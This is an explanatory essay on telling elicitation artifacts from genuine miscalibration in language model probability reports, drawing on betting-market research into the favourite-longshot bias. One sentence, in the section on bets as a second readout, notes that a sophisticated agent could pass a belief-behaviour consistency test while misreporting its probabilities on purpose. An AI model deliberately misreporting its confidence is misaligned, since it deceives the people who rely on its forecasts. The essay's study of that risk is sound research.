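# Separating elicitation artifacts from genuine miscalibration in language model probability estimates

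## What a reported probability measures and why its errors are ambiguous

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. People now also ask them for probabilities, such as the probability that a bill will pass, that a patient has kidney disease, or that the model's own answer is correct. Researchers check whether these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events occur. If a model gives 10% to a large batch of events and 3% of them happen, its reports are miscalibrated.

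There are two possible explanations for such a result. The model may misjudge the events, or it may judge them about right but report a number that doesn't match its judgment. The second kind of error, called an elicitation artifact, can come from the wording of the request, the values the scale allows, the software that selects the output, or tendencies learned in training. Better evidence might correct a misjudgment but leave an artifact unchanged, while a different question format might remove the artifact. Betting researchers have long faced the same ambiguity with the favourite-longshot bias, the pattern in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less than bets on likely ones. Bettors' beliefs can produce this pattern, but so can odds grids and payout rules.

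### Scoring a set of forecasts

Take an invented forecaster that answers 200 yes-or-no questions about future events and only ever uses three values.

| Reported probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 3 | 3% | 7 points |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 10 points |

The reported probabilities match the observed frequencies in the middle of the range but are closer to 50% than the observed frequencies at both ends, a pattern called compression.

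Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between reported probability and observed frequency, with each row weighted by its share of the questions. Here it is half of 7, plus a quarter of 0, plus a quarter of 10, or 6 points (0.06). The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the report and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 10% report scores 0.9², or 0.81, if the event happens and 0.1², or 0.01, if it doesn't. The squared differences in the three rows total 3.4, 12.0 and 5.0, and dividing their sum by 200 questions gives a Brier score of 0.102. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

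Discrimination is how well the reports rank events that happen above events that do not, and neither number isolates it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher report than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. Here 68 events happened and 132 did not, which makes 8,976 pairs, and the AUROC is 0.915.

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. In a row with report p and frequency q, the average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging over the rows then gives

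Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the weighted average of (p − q)², here 0.5 × 0.0049 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 0.005. Resolution is the spread of the row frequencies around the overall frequency of 34%, and comes to 0.127. Uncertainty is 0.34 × 0.66, or 0.224, and depends only on the questions. The sum is 0.102 again. A forecaster that gives the same number every time has zero resolution, and, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, forecasts beat that constant baseline only when their resolution exceeds their reliability term. (The name is confusing: a large reliability term is bad.)

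If the reports are relabeled as 3%, 40% and 90%, reliability falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.097, while the AUROC stays the same because the order of the reports has not changed. The Brier score improves only slightly because the seven-point gap in the 10% row adds only about 0.0025 to it, even though the report is more than three times the true frequency. For anyone pricing a bet, that error is large, since 10% implies fair odds of 9 to 1 and 3% implies about 32 to 1. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a model handles small probabilities well.

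In real models too, calibration can improve with almost no change in discrimination. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested recalibration, which corrects reported probabilities with a fitted function. It used Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the probabilities on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)). Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without special training, and no model's AUROC moved by more than 0.003. Training can also favour one quality over the other. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one open model on resolved news questions, rewarding each copy with a different scoring rule. Training with a logarithmic score produced the lowest ECE (0.043), while training with the Brier score produced the highest AUROC (0.751).

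### Three readouts

None of these metrics accounts for how the reported number was obtained. We can obtain one from a language model in at least three ways, and *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates them with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

A stated probability is one the model writes out, such as "75%" when asked how confident it is in the claim. A token probability comes from the model's output distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An example is the probability of "True" after a prompt that presents the claim and asks "True or False?" A sampled frequency is the share of replies that give a particular answer when the model is asked the same question repeatedly. If 95 of 100 replies name Fincher as the film's director, the sampled frequency is 95%.

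Stated probabilities, token probabilities and sampled frequencies measure different things. A stated probability is presented as the probability that a claim is true, but it is also a piece of text, and Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, notes that it may reflect conventions of rounding or of following instructions. A token probability is the probability of a string given the preceding text. A sampled frequency estimates how often the model gives a certain answer under certain software settings. With plain random sampling and one-token answers, it converges on the token probability.

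How often a model gives an answer can differ widely from the probability it states for that answer. Suppose a model asked to call a fair coin toss answers "heads" 90 times out of 100, but answers 50% when asked for the chance of heads. These responses don't contradict each other. The 90% measures how often the model answers "heads", so scoring it as a forecast of the coin would be a mistake.

Converting the probabilities of strings into the probability of a claim is difficult even when the question has a factual answer. Keeling and Street note that "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the *Fight Club* claim, so the probability of "Yes" alone is too low. An analyst can add the synonyms together and divide by the total for all affirmations and denials, but that leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine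 a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". In Dixon's medical example, one prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a reworded prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for urgency stays at 0.60. In Dixon's account, even that total is a fact about language and needs testing against known cases before anyone reads it as the probability that the patient is an urgent case.

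### Confidence in an answer and forecasts of events

Researchers also ask models two different questions, how likely the model's own answer is to be correct and how likely an event is to happen, and often use "confidence" for both.

A model normally gives the answer it rates most likely, so its confidence in its own answer to a yes-or-no question should rarely fall below 50%. A forecast of the probability of "yes" can fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, because whoever wrote the question decided which outcome counts as "yes". A 10% forecast corresponds to 90% confidence in the answer "no".

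The typical errors also differ. When models report confidence in their own answers, the reports cluster near the top of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68.4% of the items, and only 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and was right on 85% of those items. In event forecasting, some studies have instead found compression. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports forecasts that cluster away from 0 and 1. However, when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same correction to its own forecasts, pushing them toward 0 and 1, their Brier score got worse.

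*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected outcome probabilities and general confidence ratings from models for the same football matches. The probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win broadly matched the observed frequencies, with no consistent bias. The favoured result occurred in 49.8% of matches in the lowest confidence group and 73.1% in the highest. Higher confidence ratings therefore went with more accurate forecasts, but the ratings were not calibrated probabilities of being right.

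A well-calibrated model can look miscalibrated if it reports confidence in its own answer and the scorer reads that number as the probability of "yes". This appears to have happened in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), which gave five models 300 questions from the Kalshi prediction market. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer, then for a number from 0 to 100 expressing confidence that the answer is "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once. Yet its published accuracy and F1 score (which combines missed and false "yes" answers), together with the 40% of questions that resolved "yes", imply that it answered "no" about 230 times. It was almost certainly rating whichever answer it had chosen, but the calibration table treated each number as the probability of "yes", so a confident and correct "no" was scored as a confident and wrong "yes".

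For GPT-5.2's reports above 90%, the calibration table shows 33.7% accuracy, a gap of 62 points. Another table in the same paper shows that only 27.7% of those reports accompanied wrong answers, which makes the gap about 24 points. The second table still shows overconfidence, but less than half as much. Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked as the best calibrated of the five models, spread its numbers over the whole scale, as the literal wording of the prompt required. Part of its lead probably comes from differences in how the models interpreted the prompt.

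### From judgment to report

A simple measurement model keeps the possible sources of error apart:

report = Q(h(b) + noise)

Here b is the latent judgment, the probability that best summarises the model's assessment of the evidence. The format determines the response function h, which maps b to a position on the scale. The noise term covers variation between runs, and Q rounds the result to the values the model uses. If a model writes only multiples of five, Q rounds 3% to 5%.

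In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) fit a close relative of this model to data. They gave each of nine models 16 prompts about the same cases, with 500 cases each from kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for probabilities and others for decisions. The analysis treats every output as a noisy function of one hidden number per case. To give that number a scale, they assume that the stated probability equals it on average, which in the notation used here sets h to the identity for stated probabilities. This convention is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but an analysis that assumes it cannot by itself show that stated probabilities are undistorted.

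An assumption of this kind is necessary when the only data are reports and outcomes. Let g(b) denote how often events occur when the model judges their probability to be b, so that accurate judgment means g(b) = b. Without noise or rounding, a calibration curve plots g(h⁻¹(r)) against the report r, so it shows the combination of g and h but not either function separately.

In the earlier example, where events reported at 10% happen 3% of the time, the calibration curve would be the same whether the error came from the model's internal estimate, the answer format, or both. The estimate may be 10% and reported accurately, in which case the estimate itself is wrong. It may be 3%, which the format turns into 10%. Or it may be 6%, with the estimate and the format each contributing some of the error.

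The invented table can be read in both ways. A perfect forecaster who judges 3%, 40% and 90%, but answers in a format that shrinks log-odds to 63% of their size, would give 10%, 44% and 80%. Rounded to the nearest ten points, these become 10%, 40% and 80%, as in the table. A mediocre forecaster who sincerely judges 10%, 40% and 80% produces the same table, with the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC. Ten thousand more questions would measure the same curve more precisely but would not distinguish the two forecasters. Recalibration would not distinguish them either, since it maps 10% to 3% in both cases. The large gains from Platt scaling therefore show that much of the error was in the scale of the numbers rather than their ranking, but not whether the scale went wrong in b or in h.

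The effect of noise depends on the question set. When reports vary at random, events given unusually low or high probabilities tend to occur at rates closer to the set's average than reported. The average in the table is 34%, so noise would raise the frequency of events reported at 10%, not lower it to 3%. In a set where almost every event is rare, the same noise alone could cause events reported at 10% to occur 3% of the time.

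Comparing errors across subjects can hint at their cause. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that tends to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic series. A single fixed response function would be unlikely to produce both errors. But the two sets of questions may differ in wording and in how often the answer is "yes", so the contrast does not prove that the errors come from the system's judgments.

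### Two ways to separate them

One way to reduce this ambiguity is to change the format while holding the questions fixed. If b stays the same, any change in the reports must come from h, the noise or the rounding. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, did this for token probabilities. They kept each model's answer and its correctness label, and changed only the scoring context, the text placed before the answer when its probability is read. Over 20 combinations of model and dataset, the average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. With the bare question, the average score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, which made the answers look underconfident, but with the original prompt it was above accuracy in all 20, which made the same answers look overconfident.

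This method reveals differences between response functions, but not a distortion common to every format, which cancels out. It also assumes that b stays the same across formats. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and sampled several stated probabilities after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case was associated with which round of reasoning came before them. A format that leaves room for reasoning may therefore change the model's judgment as well as how the model expresses it.

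The other solution is to obtain a second readout that depends on the same judgment through a different response function. Choices are especially useful because their stakes imply a probability threshold. A bet that gains 19 points if the event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking at any probability above 5%. A model that states 10% and refuses the bet is acting as if its probability were below 5%, unless it dislikes risk or betting itself. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) build a test on this connection in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They ask for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, then check whether the decision still helps to predict the outcome once the stated probability is known. If it does, the model has information that its report left out. Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a pass means only that the data fit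 some roughly rational agent who holds the reported probability. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could pass while misreporting on purpose.

A second readout can also show that a reported probability is informative without showing that its scale is correct. In the best models Smolin and Wilder studied, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. This is good evidence that the stated probability reflects the model's judgment. But their main performance measure depends on ranking, and their analysis fits a separate threshold to each kind of decision, so a model that always reported 10% when it judged the probability to be 3% could score just as well.

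### Belief and genuine miscalibration

Philosophers disagree about whether it is justified to call b the model's belief. Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute degrees of confidence to models are describing real mental states that help explain behaviour. They find it plausible that models have such states, but consider the evidence inconclusive and warn that the three readouts could fail to track these states even if they exist. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal representation that meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the model's behaviour. Interpretationists have a less demanding standard, which is that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its actions well enough. This standard is the closest to what Smolin and Wilder measure.

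Distinguishing artifacts from misjudgment does not require settling that debate, because genuine miscalibration can be defined by behavior, as calibration error that persists across reasonable ways of asking and also shows in the model's choices. Suppose a model reports 10% for events that happen 3% of the time. This is genuine miscalibration if the model still gives about 10% when asked for odds or for a count out of 1,000, and also takes bets that are worth taking at 10% but not at 3%. If the report drops to 3% on a finer scale, the error was an artifact of the coarse scale. If every format yields 10% but the model's choices fit 3%, the error is also an artifact, caused by a reporting habit that the formats share.

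Mixed results are likely, so the useful quantity is how much of the seven-point gap each stage explains. People could also disagree about what counts as "reasonable", since a sufficiently odd prompt can change almost any number. A distortion that affected every report and every choice equally would count as genuine miscalibration under this definition, because nothing in the model's behaviour could distinguish it from a mistaken judgment.

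## How betting research separates market rules from bettors' beliefs

A psychologist first described the favourite-longshot bias in 1949, and economists have since developed several ways to tell how much of it comes from bettors' beliefs and how much from betting rules. These methods also apply to language models, though none fits perfectly.

### Pools, bookmakers and the bias

In pari-mutuel betting, all stakes go into a pool, the operator takes a cut, and the holders of winning tickets share the rest in proportion to their stakes. *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a $1,000 pool with a 10% cut. If bettors put $450 on the winner, the remaining $900 pays them $2 for every $1 staked. Nobody knows the final odds until betting closes. The expected payout per dollar on a horse is (1 − t)p/s, where t is the operator's cut, p is the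 horse's chance of winning and s is its share of the pool. Expected payouts are equal across horses only if each horse's share equals its chance of winning, which is why researchers read the shares as probabilities.

In fixed-odds betting, a bookmaker quotes odds and the bettor locks them in when placing the bet. Odds of 5/1 pay a profit of 5 for every 1 staked and return the stake, so the bet breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 1/6. Bookmakers quote odds slightly below fair odds to leave themselves a margin. Betting exchanges such as Betfair, and prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, let customers quote prices to one another instead. On a prediction market, a contract that costs 10 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of 10%.

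The favourite-longshot bias usually appears under both systems. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) measured it in all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random lost 23%, and betting at odds of 100/1 or longer lost 61%. The odds therefore overstated the chances of the longest shots by a factor of about 2.6 and the chances of favourites by a factor of less than 1.1. Both factors include the track's cut. Snowberg and Wolfers found similar patterns in Britain and Australia, though earlier researchers had found no bias in some samples from Hong Kong and Japan.

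### What the price grid does by itself

Researchers can calculate part of the bias without knowing anything about bettors, by assuming that everyone knows the true probabilities, rounding the fair odds to the values that the rules allow, and computing the returns. Any pattern in those returns must come from the rounding.

Koch and Shing (2008), in *Bookmaker and Pari-Mutuel Betting*, argue that the grid of odds used by bookmakers produces a favourite-longshot bias, while the grid used in pari-mutuel betting favours the opposite bias. The table shows why with illustrative numbers. In each row, the rules round a fair payout down to the next permitted value.

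| Bet | Fair payout per 1 staked | Actual payout | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker, favourite (1.09/1 cut to 1/1) | 2.09 | 2.00 | 4.3% |
| Bookmaker, longshot (49/1 cut to 40/1) | 50.00 | 41.00 | 18% |
| Pool, favourite | 1.19 | 1.10 | 7.6% |
| Pool, longshot | 31.19 | 31.10 | 0.3% |

The loss from rounding down depends on the size of the step relative to the payout. Bookmakers' steps are wide at long odds, so rounding costs longshot bettors more. The pool's steps are always ten cents, so rounding hardly affects longshots and mainly reduces payouts on favourites. The 18% in the table is close to the worst case. If the next step above 40/1 is 50/1, and fair odds are equally likely to fall anywhere between them, the average loss is about 10%.

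Racing people call the pool's rounding "breakage". The Thoroughbred Idea Foundation (2018), which campaigns against it, gives the example of a race with $100,000 in the win pool, from which the track takes 17.3%. The favourite should pay $2.09 per dollar but pays $2.00 at most North American tracks, which raises the track's effective cut to 20.9%. Bettors on overwhelming favourites can instead receive more than their fair share, because many tracks must pay at least $2.10 on a winning $2 ticket, even if the pool cannot cover it.

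The Foundation estimates that breakage averages about 0.45% of the money staked. When Kentucky began rounding to the penny instead, bettors in the win, place and show pools (bets on a horse to finish first, in the first two or in the first three) gained the equivalent of a 1.1% reduction in the track's cut, according to Horse Racing Nation's *Penny breakage may have helped Kentucky handle go up*. Breakage is far too small to explain the gap of about 55 cents per dollar that Snowberg and Wolfers found between favourites and the longest shots, and it mostly narrows that gap.

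Rounding can still mislead a researcher who has only the rounded odds. Busche and Walls (2001), in *Breakage and betting market efficiency*, analysed more than 20,000 races and found that the evidence against efficient pricing varied systematically with the expected breakage. Ignoring breakage may therefore make a test more likely to reject efficient pricing, but this result does not show whether it makes favourites or longshots look overbet. Walls and Busche (2003), in *Broken odds and the favourite-longshot bias in parimutuel betting*, found that using rounded odds instead of exact ones lowered the test statistics for favourites, and concluded that earlier studies may have overstated the favourite-longshot bias.

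That conclusion follows only if a lower statistic means that favourites win more often than their odds imply. The direction of the effect is also surprising, because rounding a favourite's payout down from $1.19 to $1.10 makes the horse look more heavily backed than it was, which should hide a favourite-longshot bias rather than exaggerate it. It is therefore unclear whether rounding raised or lowered the older estimates, although average breakage of around a cent per dollar is unlikely to have changed them much.

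People may not use all the precision that the rules allow. In *Limited cognition and clustered asset prices*, Brown and Yang studied quotes on Betfair, where odds include the stake. The permitted step is 1% of the payout at odds of 2 and 10% at odds of 50. They recorded the best quotes every second at four major British race meetings and compared round odds, such as 2, 10 and 50, with the nearest permitted values, such as 1.99, 9.8 and 48. Bettors favoured round numbers much more strongly during races, when they had more information to process, than in the 20 minutes before. But odds of 50 imply a probability of 2% and odds of 48 imply 2.08%, so rounding causes little error here. It causes large errors only when the round numbers are far apart relative to the probability.

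Kalshi contracts trade only at whole cents from 1 to 99, and this rule can cause losses even when bettors' beliefs are accurate. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025 and found that buyers of contracts below 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. If an event has a 0.3% chance, a contract on it is worth 0.3 cents but costs at least 1 cent, so a buyer at that minimum price loses 70% on average even if everybody knows the true chance. At 8 cents, rounding changes the price by at most half a cent, or about 6%, so the whole-cent rule can explain severe losses at one or two cents but not across the whole range below 10.

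Kalshi's fee formula also lowered returns more on longshots than on favorites. Traders who accepted someone else's offer paid 7% of P(1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. As a share of the price, the fee was 7% of (1 − P), or 6.7% for a 5-cent contract and 0.7% for a 90-cent one. Traders who posted offers paid no fee in this period, but their returns still showed a weaker form of the bias. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the data with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Their explanation therefore combines market rules with a small error in belief.

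A comparable test for language models rounds accurate probabilities to the values a response scale allows and scores the result. A racetrack's rules set the permitted payouts and the direction of rounding, but a model told to use any whole number from 0 to 100 may write only multiples of five, and no rule determines whether it rounds 3% to 5% or to 0%. Researchers have to infer from the model's answers which values it uses.

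### The same race under two sets of rules

Rules can also change who bets and how prices respond. Researchers can find these effects, which the grid alone does not show, by comparing prices for the same event in two markets with different rules.

British racing suits this well because bettors can back a horse either with a bookmaker or in a pari-mutuel pool, the Tote. Bruce and Johnson (2000), in *Investigating the roots of the favourite–longshot bias*, compared the two markets using 2,109 races from 1996. Sung, Johnson and Dror (2008), in *Complexity as a Guide to Understanding Decision Bias*, repeated the analysis on 8,545 races from 2004. The table gives the fitted chance of winning for horses at the same odds in each market.

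| Odds | Implied probability | Bookmaker, 1996 | Pool, 1996 | Bookmaker, 2004 | Pool, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 50% | 50.0% | 43.0% | 48.0% | 43.7% |
| 8/1 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| 50/1 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 100/1 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

In 1996, a pound bet with a bookmaker returned about £1.00 on average at even odds and about 40p at 50/1. In the pool, the averages were 86p and about 77p. Pool bettors shared the operator's cut fairly evenly, whereas longshot bettors paid most of the bookmakers' margin. A grid that costs longshot bettors about 10% would explain only a small part of the 60p gap between the bookmakers' returns at even odds and at 50/1.

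Bruce and Johnson found no significant bias in the pool. Sung and colleagues reanalysed the 1996 races with a method that accounts for competition between the horses in each race, and did find one. Their model gives horse i a winning chance of

pᵢ = sᵢ^β / Σⱼ sⱼ^β

where s is the probability implied by the odds, scaled so that the probabilities in a race add up to 1. If β is 1, the odds are right. If β is greater than 1, there is a favourite-longshot bias. For 1996 they estimated β at 1.26 for bookmakers and 1.09 for the pool, and for 2004 at 1.17 and 1.05. At 1.26, a horse with a tenth of another's implied probability wins only about an eighteenth as often. At 1.09, it wins about a twelfth as often.

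If the pool's bias comes entirely from its bettors, and bookmakers' customers are equally biased, then by these estimates bettors account for roughly a third of the bookmakers' bias in both years (0.09 of 0.26, and 0.05 of 0.17), and the way bookmakers set odds accounts for the rest.

The weakest assumption is that the two markets have similar customers. People with inside information prefer bookmakers, because they can lock in good odds before others notice. Bookmakers may therefore shorten the odds on longshots, where a small informed bet could cost them a great deal. Sung and colleagues found some support for this, since the bookmakers' bias grew with the number of horses, and so with the number of potential insiders, while the pool's bias did not. They also argued that misjudgment was not the main cause of the pool's bias, because the bias appeared in easier races but not in handicaps,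 where differing weights make the winner harder to pick. They attributed it mainly to bettors' taste for risk.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2005), in *Parimutuel versus Fixed-Odds Markets*, remove the difference in customers by putting the same bettors into both markets in a mathematical model. There are two horses, some outsiders who bet equal amounts on each, and a number of insiders with private information. Under fixed odds, competing bookmakers protect themselves from the insiders, and the implied probability π is related to the true prior probability q by

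π/(1 − π) = μ × q/(1 − q)

where μ is greater than 1 and is the same for both horses. In their worked example, μ = √((1 + α)/α), where α is the outsiders' stake on each horse divided by the most that the insiders could bet. If α is 2, a horse with a 3% chance has an implied probability of 3.6%. If α is 0.1, the implied probability is 9.3%. The bookmakers know that the chance is 3% in both cases and quote different odds only because they face different customers.

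In the pool, adding insiders instead weakens the favourite-longshot bias, because their money moves the shares closer to the true probabilities. The same information can therefore move prices in different directions under different rules. How much this matters in practice is disputed. *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?* (2025) finds that, with realistic beliefs among ordinary bettors, a small fraction of insiders barely changes the relative pricing of favourites and longshots.

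Market rules also affect when prices become informative. *Parimutuel versus fixed-odds betting* (2024) examines a hybrid market that runs a pool alongside fixed-odds betting on the same races and combines the two to set the final pool prices. Fixed odds were comparatively efficient from the start, while pool prices contained little information early on and improved as betting continued. An analyst who compared early prices might attribute an error to bettors' beliefs when it came from the pool's timing.

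Other comparisons suggest that the type of market matters more than the event. Hegarty and Whelan, in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, found a strong favourite-longshot bias in ordinary bets on a home win, draw or away win. For the same matches, odds from the Asian handicap market, which gives one team a notional head start, produced efficient forecasts. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* attributes the contrast to disagreement among bettors and to stronger competition for price-sensitive customers in the handicap market. But a handicap brings most bets closer to even chances, so that market offers less evidence about real longshots. Metsola (2010), in *Evidence on the Favorite-Longshot Bias as a Supply-Side Phenomenon*, found that bookmakers' odds diverged rapidly from those on betting exchanges as the event became less likely, which also suggests that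 the way bookmakers set prices contributes to the bias.

The equivalent for a language model is to ask the same questions in several formats, as Kim and Kang did when they changed only the scoring context. This comparison is cleaner in one respect, because the same model answers every time, whereas two betting markets attract different people. Bettors also move their money when they spot better odds elsewhere, which pulls the two markets' prices together. A gap between the markets may therefore understate the effect of their rules, but no similar process pulls a model's answers together across formats.

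### Predicting one kind of bet from another

Comparing markets does little to explain why bettors favour longshots. They may enjoy risk or misjudge small probabilities, and the prices of bets on a single winner cannot distinguish these explanations. Snowberg and Wolfers use two simple models to show why.

In the risk-love model, bettors know a horse's true chance p but value a win at odds of O/1 as U(O), on a scale where not betting is worth 1. They keep betting until pU(O) = 1. In the misperception model, bettors care only about average winnings but treat p as a different probability, π(p), and keep betting until π(p)(O + 1) = 1. Suppose a 100/1 horse wins once in 259 races, so that bettors lose 61% of their stakes on average. Either they value a win as if it paid 259 instead of 101, or they treat a 0.39% chance as 0.99%. Any set of odds and results can be fitted perfectly by choosing a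 suitable U or a suitable π.

A second kind of bet breaks the tie. An exacta is a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. Suppose horse A wins and horse B comes second. Write O_A for the odds on A to win and O_B|A for the odds on B to come second if A wins. The predicted exacta odds are then

Risk-love: U⁻¹(U(O_A) × U(O_B|A))

Misperception: (O_A + 1)(O_B|A + 1) − 1

In the risk-love model, bettors treat the exacta as one very risky bet, and their taste for risk applies to the whole payout. In the misperception model, they judge each step separately, and most steps have moderate probabilities, which they misjudge only slightly.

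In the paper's example, horse A is at 4/1 and horse B at 9/1, so their implied chances of winning are 20% and 10%. If A wins, B's implied chance of coming second is 10% divided by the remaining 80%, or 12.5%, which is 7/1. The misperception model then predicts exacta odds of 5 × 8 − 1, or 39/1, for A first and B second, and 44/1 for the reverse order. The average odds for such pairs matched both predictions.

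Snowberg and Wolfers then tested both models on the races for which they had combined-bet payouts. These bets included exactas, quinellas (the first two horses in either order) and trifectas (the first three in order). Snowberg and Wolfers estimated U and π from win bets alone, then used the estimates to predict the price of a contract paying $1 if the combined bet won.

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, risk-love | Average error, misperception | Misperception model closer |
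|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The misperception model did better on every type of bet, though only narrowly on quinellas, and its errors were still large. A sharper test used exacta and quinella prices together to predict which of the top two horses had won. The misperception model's predictions were positively related to the results (a coefficient of 0.63), while the risk-love model's were negatively related (−0.59). The risk-love model fails because it attributes a large premium for risk to the long odds on an exacta, and so underestimates the chance of whichever finishing order it is applied to.

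This is strong evidence against a simple taste for risk, but it supports misperception only if bettors judge each step of a combination in turn. If they instead misjudge the chance of the whole combination, the misperception model makes the same predictions as the risk-love model. Snowberg and Wolfers also note that π could describe a preference for certain kinds of gamble rather than a mistaken belief. *The Longshot Bias Is a Context Effect* proposes instead that the appeal of a payout depends on the other payouts on offer. Its model fits historical British odds better than standard versions of the risk-love and misperception models, and in its experiments the presence of other gambles shifted people from a safe bet to a risky one.

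Bettors may also get their misperceptions from the track. American tracks publish predicted "morning-line" odds, which have no formal effect on the final payouts. *Parallax and Tax* (2019) finds that the accuracy of a track's morning-line odds predicts the size of the bias there. An earlier version of the paper, *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018), argues that tracks mislead uninformed bettors on purpose, because the mispricing attracts informed bettors and the track takes a cut of their stakes. If so, the uninformed bettors' beliefs are wrong because the track published misleading odds.

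For a language model, the same method means fitting a correction to one kind of answer and testing whether it predicts another, such as the probability of two events together or a choice between bets. The analogy is weakest where the model can calculate one answer from the others. A model that states 20% and 12.5% for two events may multiply them to get 2.5% for the combination. The answers would then agree because of arithmetic, even if both original numbers were distorted. In the exacta market, by contrast, the price of a combination comes from the money bet on it.

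### How grouping changed the result on Polymarket

All three methods need a reliable estimate of the bias, and *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) shows how much that estimate can depend on how the data are averaged. The paper analyses 588 million trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to March 2026. Polymarket groups related contracts under one event. For example, a presidential election is one event with a separate contract for each candidate. The table shows the returns on purchases below 10 cents, calculated as if every buyer had held the contract until the outcome was known.

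| What gets equal weight | Return per dollar | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3 cents | −47.0 to +8.3 |
| Each contract | −6.3 cents | −8.4 to −4.2 |
| Each event | +4.1 cents | +1.3 to +6.9 |

The purchases are the same in every row. Events with many contracts tended to have worse longshot returns, and weighting each contract equally counts those events many times. Giving each event equal weight raised the return by about 10 cents. Buyers spent most on longshots in events where longshots did badly, so weighting by dollars lowered the return by 23 cents. Contracts at 90 cents or more made a small profit under all three methods.

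The pattern also varied by subject. Bets on political longshots lost 46 cents per dollar. Bets on sports longshots gained 18 cents, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a large loss. A general tendency to overestimate small probabilities would not easily explain why the bias is clear in politics but not evident in sports. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found longshot losses among experienced traders and in markets without reported fees, so neither inexperience nor fees can fully explain them.

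Percentage returns and probability errors can have opposite signs. With each contract weighted equally, longshots lost 6.3% but paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. For example, if one contract costs 1 cent and pays off 0.5% of the time, and another costs 8 cents and pays off 9% of the time, the average error is +0.25 points but the average return is −19%. The errors are −0.5 and +1 points, while the returns are −50% and +12.5%.

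Researchers who test language models face the same choice. A question about who will win a party's nomination can supply 20 low-probability forecasts that all depend on one result, so researchers should check whether small-probability errors remain when each event counts once. The dollar-weighted figure does not carry over to models, because it measures what buyers in a market gained or lost, and a model's forecasts have no natural equivalent of money spent.

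### Prices and average beliefs

A more basic objection to reading beliefs from odds is that a price need not equal the average belief of the people who trade at it. Bürgi and colleagues review the theory. In a model by the economist Charles Manski, traders care only about expected profit and put all their money into the contract they prefer. A price of p is then compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². At a price of 10 cents, the average trader could believe anything from 1% to 19%. If such contracts pay off 3% of the time, the traders' average belief might be correct or even too low.

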